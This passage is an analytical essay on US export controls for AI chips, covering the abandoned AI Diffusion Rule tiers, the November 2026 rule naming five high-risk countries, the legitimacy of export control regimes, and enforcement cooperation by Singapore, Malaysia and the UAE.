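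The exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system cannot generate text, images, audio, video or software. ByteDance could use rented chips to choose which TikTok videos a user sees, but could not rely on this exception for a chatbot.

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese or other listed companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS may take up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that waits even a few weeks to apply might not have an answer in time. An operator that continues without a licence risks "future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant" for these operators, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume the same 12 million TPP threshold. According to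 WilmerHale, the rule also does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it regulate access to chips over the cloud, but Congress has not passed the bill. The agency's best answer is that it is formally controlling chips, which it can plainly regulate, and only considering what the data centre will do with them. This argument is more convincing for new shipments than for chips that a foreign company has held for years.

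BIS went further in the preamble by reinterpreting the 2023 control on Chinese buyers. That control covers exports "for an entity" based in an arms-embargoed country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS wrote that the phrase had always included cases in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Companies that had read it more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about these earlier projects contestable. The claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014, at least where the Chinese company was only renting.

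### What BIS removed and kept

The rule deleted the tiers and the control on model weights. It also deleted the exceptions that allowed sales to companies in Tier 1 and small orders from Tier 2, and the validated end user status for data centres. The older validated end user programme, which is not specific to data centres, is still available.

BIS kept the exception for chips that a company receives for manufacturing, as well as the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule.

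Checks on chip factories became stricter, and a factory now needs a licence to supply an advanced data-centre chip to a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, whatever the destination. According to Holland & Knight, a designer can count as authorised only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5. Group A:1 lists the Wassenaar members that BIS accepts, so regime membership still has some effect on access to advanced chips. Israel belongs to no regime, and its chip designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

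### A list of risky destinations and individual deals

The arrangement that replaced the tiers has two parts. BIS lists destinations and types of customer that need a licence, and the US government negotiates individual deals with some governments and companies that want large numbers of chips. The deals may come with conditions, such as security measures and investment, that no regulation sets out for everyone. The table shows how the treatment of some typical buyers has changed:

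| Buyer | October 2023 rules | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No licence | Licence for large orders, within a cap | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No licence | Licence for large orders, within a cap | Licence, decided case by case |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No licence | Validated status, or a licence within the cap | No licence, but monthly reports |
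| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence for large orders, within a cap | Licence, presumption of approval |
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | No licence | Allowed, but not for training above 10^26 operations | Licence for the exporter or data centre, decided case by case |

The tiers gave every country a status, and most countries were capped. Under the new arrangement, most countries outside the D groups have no licence requirement of their own, and Polish and Indian companies can buy any number of chips if they do not rent too many to Chinese customers. BIS now has to decide only whether a country is risky enough to list, rather than compare the trustworthiness of countries such as Portugal and Spain.

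Governments also know less in advance about how many chips they can get. Under the tiers, a Tier 2 government could read its allocation in the regulations and work out how to double it. Malaysia now has no published figure, and G42 and Humain got their approvals through negotiations. BIS has set a quantity limit for China, however. When it made it possible to sell H200-class chips there in January 2026, it capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of those to American customers (Federal Register, 2026).

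BIS also replaced the tiers' reward, a larger allocation, with the threat of penalties. It is watching for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in American export controls. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List. This gives a government outside the list a reason to police its data centres, even if it has no agreement with Washington.

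The new arrangement resembles an export control regime even less than the tiers did. Regime members agree on a list of goods and each decides its own licences. Here, the United States alone chose the five countries and the 12 million TPP threshold. Regime members also make no promise to invest in one another's data centres. The closest similarity is that BIS considers the quality of a government's export controls when it reviews licences for the five countries, much as Wassenaar's members do when a country applies to join. Good controls may help a Malaysian company get chips, but Malaysia still has no say in the rules.

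## Legitimacy: who decides, by what criteria and with whose consent

Malaysia has no say in the American rules that now determine whether its companies may buy AI chips. Poland had no say in the tiers, and governments outside the export control regimes have no say in the lists that regime members write. Whether any of them has a fair complaint depends on what makes such controls legitimate.

Legitimacy is different from legality. Congress gave BIS wide powers over exports in 2018, but that gives a government in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur no reason to accept its decisions. An arrangement is legitimate, in the sense used here, if the governments it affects have good reason to go along with it even when it costs them something. Three questions help to judge this:

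- Did the affected governments have a say?
- Did the decision-makers publish their criteria and apply them evenly?
- Does the result serve a purpose that the affected governments share?

An institution can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A criminal court gives defendants no vote on the law, yet most people accept its verdicts because the law is public and applies to everyone. A private club may let its members vote on everything and still treat outsiders unfairly. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew a similar distinction between "input" legitimacy, which comes from participation, and "output" legitimacy, which comes from good results.

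### How BIS decided on the tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security worked on the tiers for about a year. In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, it described this work as a policy process with "partners across the U.S. Government" and named only American departments and agencies as partners.

The law exempts BIS's export rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments on it. BIS therefore published the tiers as an interim final rule and invited comments until 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying. Foreign governments could comment, as companies could, but only after BIS had assigned their countries to tiers.

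BIS defended the 120-day delay by citing the Export Control Reform Act, which requires its rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The delay helped companies to prepare. BIS gave no such delay in November 2026, when the rule that replaced the tiers became binding on publication. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the comment period on that rule does not delay compliance.

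BIS had argued in 2023 that consulting in advance would let buyers stockpile chips. This argument was weaker for the 2025 tiers, because BIS counted exports against each country's allocation from the day the rule took effect, four months before anyone had to comply. A buyer that rushed to import chips in those months would only have used up its country's allocation sooner. BIS could have published a draft, consulted governments, and counted exports from the date of the draft.

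### What governments said in early 2025

The European Commission responded on 13 January 2025, the day the White House announced the rule. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states and their companies. They argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and hoped to find a solution with the next one.

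The Commission had told Washington its views but could not change the result. Its complaint was mostly about that result, and it did not ask for a vote on American export rules.

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, publicly opposed the restrictions while his country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Swiss officials raised the matter with the US government. India sought better access when Narendra Modi met Donald Trump on 13 February 2025. In a joint statement, the two leaders promised a plan to speed up the building of American AI infrastructure in India, cooperation on access to processors, and fewer regulatory barriers. They also mentioned the controls needed to protect the technology.

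China, whose position the rule hardly changed, made the broadest objection. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls.

By May, industry and American partners and allies were protesting the rule's effects, according to Morrison Foerster. Those protests were part of the background to the decision not to enforce it, though BIS also gave domestic reasons.

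### The split in the EU single market

The Commission had a further reason to object, because the tiers divided the EU's single market. Goods move freely between EU countries, and EU law requires no licence to send most dual-use goods from one member state to another.

If a data-centre operator in Madrid with a Tier 1 certificate had wanted to sell 3,000 used H100s to a company in Lisbon, EU law would have treated this as an ordinary domestic sale. But the certificate would have required the operator to ask the US government first.

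The certificate's limit on renting out computing power also applied between EU neighbours, so a Spanish cloud company could not have let a Portuguese developer train a model above the 10^26 threshold without BIS's approval.

The rule also split the EU's own projects between tiers. In December 2024 the EU had chosen sites for its first "AI factories", publicly funded supercomputers for AI companies and researchers. Five of the seven host countries were in Tier 1, but Greece and Luxembourg were in Tier 2. The EU body that buys these machines has its headquarters in Luxembourg, so on a literal reading of the certificate even a machine in Spain would have had a Tier 2 owner.

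The rule had some grounds for treating EU countries differently, because export control is largely a matter for national authorities, which do not all enforce the rules equally well. The United States had also treated EU countries differently before, for example by leaving Cyprus and Malta out of its most favoured Country Group. But those differences affected two small economies, whereas the tiers put most member states in a less favoured group. No EU government could fix this by improving its own law, because the same common rules already applied to member states in both tiers.

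### The case against the tiers

The objections add up to an argument with three premises:

1. BIS ranked states without their consent.
2. BIS did not disclose the criteria for the ranking.
3. No route led from Tier 2 into Tier 1.

Conclusion: states in Tier 2 had good reason to resent their rank.

The rule's text supports the first premise. A government could influence its treatment only by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips, and only after BIS had put it in Tier 2. American officials would then decide whether the assurances were good enough.

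The second premise is false as stated, because BIS published its two criteria for Tier 1, although it worded them loosely. A country's government needed measures "to prevent diversion" of chips, but only measures "with a view to preventing" diversion of model weights. Measures can have that aim even if they do not work.

BIS did not disclose how it applied its criteria, which damages the rule's legitimacy nearly as much as withholding the criteria would have. Portugal's government could tell that it had failed at least one of two tests, but not which one, by how much, or what Spain had done better. No one outside the US government could check whether BIS had applied the tests evenly.

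The third premise is true of governments but not of companies. A government that gave assurances could earn a larger allocation, but the rule set out no procedure for adding a country to Tier 1. BIS promised to review the allocations every year with the State, Energy and Defense departments, but made no such promise about the tiers.

The rule published the conditions a company in Poland had to meet for national validated end user status, which would free it from the country cap, but the Polish government could not find out how to move the country out of Tier 2. BIS wrote that it wanted the country allocations to encourage companies to qualify for the status.

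The lack of a vote and of a detailed explanation may not fully account for Poland's resentment. Poland had no vote on its place in Country Group A:5 either, and BIS publishes no detailed assessments for that group. But A:5 gave Poland a privilege, and governments seldom complain about the procedure behind a favourable decision. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule placed Poland below countries it regarded as its equals and capped its companies' chip purchases. Better procedure might have softened the complaint, but a Polish government that had received a detailed explanation would probably still have objected to the cap.

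### The case for the tiers

Defenders of the tiers can start from a supplier's right to choose its customers. No state has a general right to buy another's most sensitive technology, and even members of the export control regimes have not promised to supply one another. On this view, Poland was never entitled to the access it lost.

World trade law generally forbids export quotas and discrimination between trading partners, but it makes an exception for measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that a government cannot decide entirely for itself when the exception applies. The United States disagrees, and when China brought a complaint about the 2022 chip controls, Washington replied that the organization was not the right place to settle questions of national security.

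The United States is also an unusual supplier because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule claimed authority over these chips worldwide through the foreign direct product rule. The claim had some basis, since American companies design the chips and American technology goes into making them, but it meant that Washington was deciding whom a Taiwanese factory could supply as well as whom American companies could.

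Another defence of the tiers is that every American export list is unilateral. BIS drew up the Country Groups, the Entity List and the October 2023 controls without asking the countries or companies concerned, so critics need to explain what was special about the tiers. One difference is that the tiers limited more than a hundred countries that BIS had not accused of anything, while the earlier chip controls singled out countries that BIS considered risky and left most others alone. The tiers also capped how much a whole country could license, while the earlier lists determined whether a sale needed a licence.

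The best practical defence is that few buyers would have noticed, since most orders were small enough for the low-volume exception. But this argument counts orders, not chips. If 99 customers each bought 100 chips and one bought 50,000, then 99 percent of the orders would be small, but they would contain only about a sixth of the chips:

9,900 ÷ 59,900 ≈ 17 percent

The remaining chips would go to the kind of large data centre governments were trying to attract. The defence is sound for a university in Kenya, but not for Malaysia or India, whose planned data centres would have needed many times the allocation.

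### Whose purpose did the tiers serve?

The preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule gave several purposes, some of which were easier for other governments to share. Almost every government has an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The Bureau also expected a staged release to give experts time to study each generation of AI models and develop safety measures before the most advanced weights and the largest clusters spread worldwide. A Tier 2 government might accept a delay for that reason, especially since its people could still use the models over the internet.

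But the preamble also said that national security required the United States to maintain technological leadership in AI. A Tier 2 government had little reason to share that aim, particularly if it hoped to build its own AI industry. The ban on sales to Tier 3 served the security aim, while the requirement that American cloud companies keep at least half of their computing power at home had more to do with leadership. BIS could argue that the two aims were inseparable, because the United States could not enforce any safeguards on a technology it no longer led. That may be right, but other countries would still have to trust the United States to use its lead well.

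### Are the export control regimes a cartel?

The regimes do better than the tiers on consent, at least among their members, who chose to join and can block changes to the common list. Non-members have no such control, although they are affected whenever a member refuses to sell them something.

Many developing countries have long seen the regimes as clubs of rich suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, for example, restricted trade that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised to encourage. Article IV of the treaty gives its parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them partly in return for this promise, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which most of them had no seat, then added conditions to the trade.

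Iran and others have made a similar complaint about the Australia Group. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to restrict one another's peaceful chemical trade in ways incompatible with the convention. Critics say the Australia Group's controls do this when they affect countries that have signed the convention and accepted its inspections. Members answer that they only require licences, refuse few of them, and need the controls to meet their own duty not to help anyone make chemical weapons.

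The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly complained of undue restrictions on exports for peaceful purposes. It wants agreements that all states can negotiate and that treat them alike.

Calling the four export control regimes a cartel is partly inaccurate, because a cartel restricts supply, usually to raise prices, and none of the regimes sets quantities. The charge of rationing fits the tiers better. Critics have a stronger case when they say that suppliers write the rules and customers have to live with them.

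#### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's case shows that public criteria can still shut a country out. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has turned India down because India is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India could join it only by giving up its nuclear weapons, which it does not intend to do.

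In 2008 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow civilian nuclear sales to India, although they normally bar such sales to a country that keeps part of its nuclear programme outside international inspections. India has since argued that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a factor to consider when admitting new members to the group, not a condition. After the group failed to admit India at a meeting in Seoul in 2016, the Indian foreign ministry blamed procedural hurdles raised by "one country", clearly meaning China. China wanted the group to agree first on general rules for applicants outside the treaty, which would also cover Pakistan.

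India therefore knew more about its exclusion from the group than Portugal knew about its exclusion from Tier 1. It knew the test, why it had not met it, and roughly who was opposed. This did not make the outcome much more acceptable to India, but it gave Indian diplomats specific points to dispute.

#### China's General Assembly resolution

In December 2021 China brought a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology to the UN General Assembly. The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged states to drop any that conflicted with their treaty obligations. It passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and the EU countries voted against it, and Western governments saw it as an attempt to weaken export control regimes.

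The vote showed that the complaint had wide support, but the 78 votes came from only about 40 percent of the UN's 193 members. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding.

China was also poorly placed to speak for excluded countries. It had some reason to object to regimes that restrict membership, because the Missile Technology Control Regime had turned down its application in 2004 over concerns about its exports. But it belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and was using its position there to keep India out.

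### A duty on every state: Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 takes a different approach by requiring every state to have effective controls on the export and transit of materials that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. Its main purpose is to keep such weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council adopted it in April 2004, after the discovery of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's secret nuclear supply network.

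The resolution binds all UN members, whether or not they belong to a regime, and does not rank them. Kenya and Germany have the same duty, although Germany has far more officials to carry it out. The resolution therefore invites states that need help to ask for it and those that can help to offer it.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 did not have every state's consent. The vote was unanimous, but the Council has only 15 members. Several governments, including Pakistan, which was then on the Council and voted in favour, worried that it was making law for the whole world without a treaty. The Council held an open debate before the vote, in which many non-members spoke, and the final text says that the resolution does not override existing weapons treaties. States therefore had a chance to shape a rule that applied to everyone. Tier 2 countries had no such chance to shape the AI Diffusion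 Rule, which did not apply to all countries equally.

As it stands, Resolution 1540 would be a poor basis for controlling AI chips. It contains no common list of goods, and it is about weapons of mass destruction, whereas American officials are also worried about China's armed forces and its AI industry. China has a veto in the Security Council and would not vote for a resolution aimed at itself. Universal agreement was possible in 2004 because every permanent member of the Council feared the threat that the resolution addressed.

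### The five countries named in 2026

The November 2026 list avoids the tiers' most obvious fault, which was ranking the whole world. It still includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without their consent, and it gives more weight to a single criterion, the risk of diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worded that criterion in two ways. It wrote that the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the summary of the rule, but called the risk "unacceptable" in the background section. These tests differ because a risk can be higher than normal and still be acceptable. The first test also means little unless BIS says what the normal risk is. A&O Shearman describes the finding as "higher-than-normal and/or unacceptable", which doesn't settle which test a country would have to pass to get off the list.

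Public evidence from outside the rule supports some of its choices. *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an article by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, as saying that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. Reported cases are an imperfect measure because they depend partly on where investigators and journalists have looked.

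According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. But the article mainly attributes this to data centres renting computing power to Chinese companies, which appeared to be legal at the time. The high imports are therefore weak evidence that chips were physically going to China. They better support the new worldwide control on renting, which would apply to these countries even if BIS had not listed them.

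The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a statement on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the rule. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce began investigating in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and carried out an on-site check in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that same month. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful.

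The case shows why BIS would worry about Singapore, but Singaporean authorities took part in the on-site check, which counts in the country's favour. It is hard to tell from one company whether the problem lay with Singapore's controls or with American enforcement. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed the Commerce Department, saying it had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

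None of this evidence concerns Brazil, which is outside the region and was not among the importers that the National Law Review named. BIS may have intelligence about Brazil that it cannot publish. If so, the Brazilian government, much like Portugal's in 2025, has a published criterion but no way to check how BIS applied it.

The criterion also looks uneven when Singapore is compared with the United Arab Emirates. American officials suspected leaks in the UAE too, but Holland & Knight notes that the rule exempts transactions there that involve only preapproved organisations. Singapore has no list of preapproved organisations, and CNA names telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects among the Singaporean buyers most affected. BIS might answer that the UAE earned its exemption by negotiating security commitments, but the difference would then rest on that bargain rather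 than on the underlying risk.

The exemption for American companies raises another doubt, because any danger from weak customs checks or ports would also affect an American data centre in Malaysia. BIS evidently thinks the owner matters more than the place, perhaps because it can punish an American parent company more easily. But Japanese and German companies also face strict export controls at home, and they still need licences in Malaysia. Other governments may reasonably suspect that the list favours American cloud companies as well as preventing diversion.

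#### Reactions in Beijing and Singapore

China condemned the rule on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion, accused Washington of interfering in normal trade and technological cooperation, and said Beijing would take necessary measures to protect its rights and interests.

This complaint is partly justified, since the rule threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and BIS will judge what counts as tolerating it. But China is defending its own companies' access to chips, and it objects selectively to controls that reach into other countries. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, although it suspended the measure a month later.

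The timing made the purpose of the American rule less clear. President Trump was about to visit China, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that the restrictions could give Washington a "fresh bargaining chip". If the United States relaxed the list in return for Chinese concessions on another issue, the five governments' status would have depended on a negotiation in which they took no part.

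Singapore reacted more cautiously than China. It began talks with American officials about how the rule would apply and looked for ways to let legitimate companies keep their access to advanced technology. It also said it would not tolerate businesses using their presence in Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Singapore thus accepted the stated aim of the list, but its talks about the terms began only after BIS had set them.

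## Buy-in: what governments were offered and what they did

Buy-in is the help a government actually gives in enforcing a control, such as passing supporting laws, sharing information, letting inspectors in and prosecuting people who divert goods. A government can give this help even if it dislikes the control, or praise the control and do nothing. The European Commission protested against the tiers in January 2025, but its protest is poor evidence of whether European customs officers would have looked for smuggled chips.

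### Why the tiers might have cost cooperation

BIS can refuse a sale, but it has no power to search a warehouse in Malaysia. Suppose a Singaporean company orders servers from an American supplier, names a Malaysian data centre as the user, and then sends them to China. American officials can find out about the order and its declared destination. Only Malaysian customs would have a record of the servers leaving, and only if the smuggler declared them. Only Malaysian police could enter the data centre and count what was left.

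Enforcing the caps depended on other governments' cooperation, and critics argued that the tiers would have weakened it, because a government that Washington has ranked below its neighbours has less reason to spend police time on an American rule. CSIS expected Tier 2 governments to go along with the rule in public but resent it in private. It accepted that few of them would ever have trained a leading AI model, but thought they would still resent being forbidden to try.

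The tiers could also have discouraged governments from looking for smugglers. If the risk of diversion kept a country out of Tier 1, every case its police uncovered might count against it. BIS did not explain whether it would treat an investigation as a sign of good enforcement or of a smuggling problem.

Washington can act without local help by asking Nvidia for sales records, arresting people in the United States and putting foreign companies on the Entity List. But these tools mostly work after someone has discovered the diversion.

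Defenders of the tiers can reply that access to scarce chips is a strong incentive. In early 2025 no country but the United States could sell comparable chips in quantity, so a government that wanted large data centres had to satisfy Washington even if it disliked its tier. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, took this view of the replacement rule in November 2026. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him as saying that anyone who wants American chips has "to comply with the US rules and regulations".

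Both arguments could be right. A government might sign an agreement to get chips and then put little effort into enforcing it, and American officials would find that hard to detect.

### What a larger allocation was worth

A Tier 2 government that gave Washington security assurances could have had its country's allocation raised by up to 50,000 H100 equivalents. CSIS put the price of that many H100s at roughly $1.25 billion:

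$1,250,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $25,000 per H100

The $1.25 billion figure overstates the reward, because the country's companies would have had to pay that money themselves. The government would have gained only permission for them to buy the chips. That permission was worth the extra value of owning the chips over the next best choice, which for most buyers was renting from an American cloud company. If owning them was worth 10 percent of the purchase price more than renting, the reward came to $125 million over three years.

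For most countries a doubled allocation was worth nothing, since they would not have used up the original one. CSIS found that only four Tier 2 countries had more than one gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity planned. Malaysia needed more chips, but even the doubled allocation would have filled less than 8 percent of the capacity it was designing for advanced Nvidia chips.

National validated end user status was a larger benefit. By 2027 each approved company could have held 320,000 H100 equivalents in one country, which would cost about $8 billion at roughly $25,000 each. BIS also wanted applicants to have their government's assurance, so a government might have signed mainly to help its largest data-centre companies qualify.

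Nobody has published an estimate of what alignment would have cost, and the cost would have varied widely between countries. Singapore already had export control laws. According to a researcher quoted by CNA, Indonesia has no dedicated system and relies on scattered customs and trade laws, so it would have had to build one. CSIS pointed out that many companies had installed Chinese networking equipment because it was cheaper, and that replacing it to qualify for validated status would be complicated and expensive.

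Malaysia had more at stake with Chinese customers than with Chinese equipment. Industry estimates from November 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That is roughly 700 megawatts, whereas 50,000 extra H100s would have needed about 60 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule did not require Malaysia to turn those customers away, but a government that aligned itself with Washington could expect US officials to raise the issue.

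No government appears to have signed an arrangement to raise its allocation. BIS's list of countries with a larger allocation was still empty in late July 2025. Governments had little reason to hurry, since a new American president took office five days after BIS published the rule and companies did not have to comply until mid-May. The United Arab Emirates had a memorandum of understanding with Washington, but CSIS said it predated the rule.

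The offer was therefore never really tested. The actions of Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE show how governments respond to American pressure and rewards in general, but not how they would have behaved if the caps had been in force.

### Singapore's investigations

Singapore acted against suspected chip smuggling within weeks of the tiers' publication, but for other reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, and a US congressional committee alleged that it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore. On 26 February, the authorities in Singapore raided 22 sites, and prosecutors charged three men the next day.

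K Shanmugam, then Singapore's minister for law and home affairs, said in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* that the investigation into Nvidia exports began with an anonymous tip and that no foreign government had asked for it. He denied that the case was connected with evasion of American controls, but press reports suggested it was, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025).

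The charges show how Singapore can punish diversion without enforcing American law. Prosecutors accused two of the men of falsely promising a supplier that its servers would go only to authorised users, and the third of naming a false end user. Lying to a supplier like this can be fraud in Singapore whatever the goods are. American controls matter here only because they make suppliers ask where the goods are going.

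This approach has a gap, because there may be no fraud if the supplier knows the truth. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others. It accused them of sending about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. A Singaporean prosecutor would have trouble arguing that a supplier was deceived if one of its executives had arranged the diversion.

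The following month Shanmugam told Parliament that Singapore would "only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). Members of export control regimes also enforce only their own laws, but because their lists match, a smuggled shipment is likely to break the law in each member country it passes through. Singapore has no agreement with the United States to match controls on AI chips. If it adopted a control list entry like the European Union's, its customs officers could stop a shipment for lacking a Singaporean licence, without having to prove that anyone had lied.

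#### Who failed to share information?

Singapore says it asked for help in the Megaspeed case and got little. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that Singapore had begun investigating the company in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested. Investigators wanted records from Supermicro, which they believed had supplied the servers, but received very little and told their American counterparts so.

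Shanmugam told Parliament that the United States had not contacted Singapore to share information about any Singaporean involvement in the chip smuggling alleged in a March 2026 indictment.

The US State Department said it had nothing to add on cooperation between the two investigations, and the FBI did not respond to The Straits Times. Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. If Singapore's account is roughly right, an unwilling local government was not the main obstacle in this case.

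#### Singapore offers to facilitate American checks

Singapore let BIS check Megaspeed on site in June 2025. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced that it was adding Singapore to its list of risky countries, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate more checks. In The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, he said the government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using their chips.

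He was less confident about chips that companies buy through Singapore for use elsewhere. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only about 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most of the chips never enter Singapore, so its customs officers cannot inspect them.

On 24 November Wong said Singapore and the United States were working out how "America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He said the task was complex because Singapore lacked full information about where the chips ended up.

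The tiers would have offered Singapore little in return for help with export enforcement. A larger allocation benefits countries that want to install more chips, but Singapore limits new data centres to save electricity, and in 2024 it set aside 300 megawatts for their growth. Singapore matters to export enforcement because of its trading companies, which would gain nothing from a higher national cap.

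### Malaysia's permits and its missing records

Malaysia did more than Singapore to change its rules. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country, but companies need no licence to import them. The Straits Times linked the permits to earlier allegations of smuggling, and *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (November 2026), a news report, linked them to pressure from Washington.

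Malaysia introduced its permit rule two months after BIS abandoned the tiers, so the rule was not a bid for a larger allocation. The case shows that pressure can change a government's rules without a published ranking or reward.

The rule covered chips leaving the country but gave officials no record of who had imported them. On 1 December 2026 Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported that he had asked Washington for a list of importers. Malaysia also did not require data centres to name their customers.

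Without import records, an exit permit requirement is easy to avoid. Suppose a company imports 10,000 chips, sends 2,000 to China without declaring them, and shows inspectors the other 8,000. The inspectors could notice that chips were missing only if they knew that 10,000 had arrived.

On 12 November 2026 Johari announced that Malaysia would fill part of this gap with a planned law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects by then, and 55 were operating.

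Electricity use would be a weak check. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 missing chips would reduce consumption by about 1.25 megawatts:

1,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kW = 1,250 kW

In a 100-megawatt data centre, this could easily be lost in normal variation. Tom's Hardware, a technology site that The Vanguard USA cites, called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from electricity use alone. The site also noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to provide serial numbers or accept inspections.

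The plan became narrower and more definite over the next two weeks. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Johari said the duty would apply only to chips under American export controls. The digital ministry expected to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Johari's ministry was still gathering information about Chinese customers. An analyst at MBSB Research found this understandable, because operators had never been required to report their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies that only rent out space and power may not know who is using the computers.

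#### From no investigation to compliance

Malaysia's position on Speedmatrix, the local arm of Megaspeed, changed within days. On 10 November 2026 Johari said the company was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, he could not see which law he would use to investigate it. On 13 November his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking customs records. By 18 November he was describing investigations into possible re-exports, though he had not yet seen documents proving any.

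Malaysia also said it would tell data-centre operators not to serve companies on the US Entity List. In an interview on 25 November, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised to comply with the new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

The threat of losing chips probably helped bring about this change. Analysts at CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a six-month disruption and delays to a quarter of ongoing construction could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. But Johari announced the disclosure plan four days before BIS released the rule, so BIS's country list was not the only cause. Revelations about Megaspeed had already put Malaysia under scrutiny, and it was expecting new American controls.

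BIS is now better able to answer Malaysia's request for names. Since 19 November it has required licence applications and monthly reports, which would give Malaysian customs much of the list it lacks if the United States agreed to share them.

### The United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Thailand

The UAE's cooperation is harder to judge from outside. Its promise to align its security regulations with American ones, and G42's break with Chinese suppliers, support the argument that access to scarce chips is a strong incentive. But the UAE and G42 made these concessions in negotiations over particular licences and agreements, and the UAE could offer investment on a scale few other governments can match.

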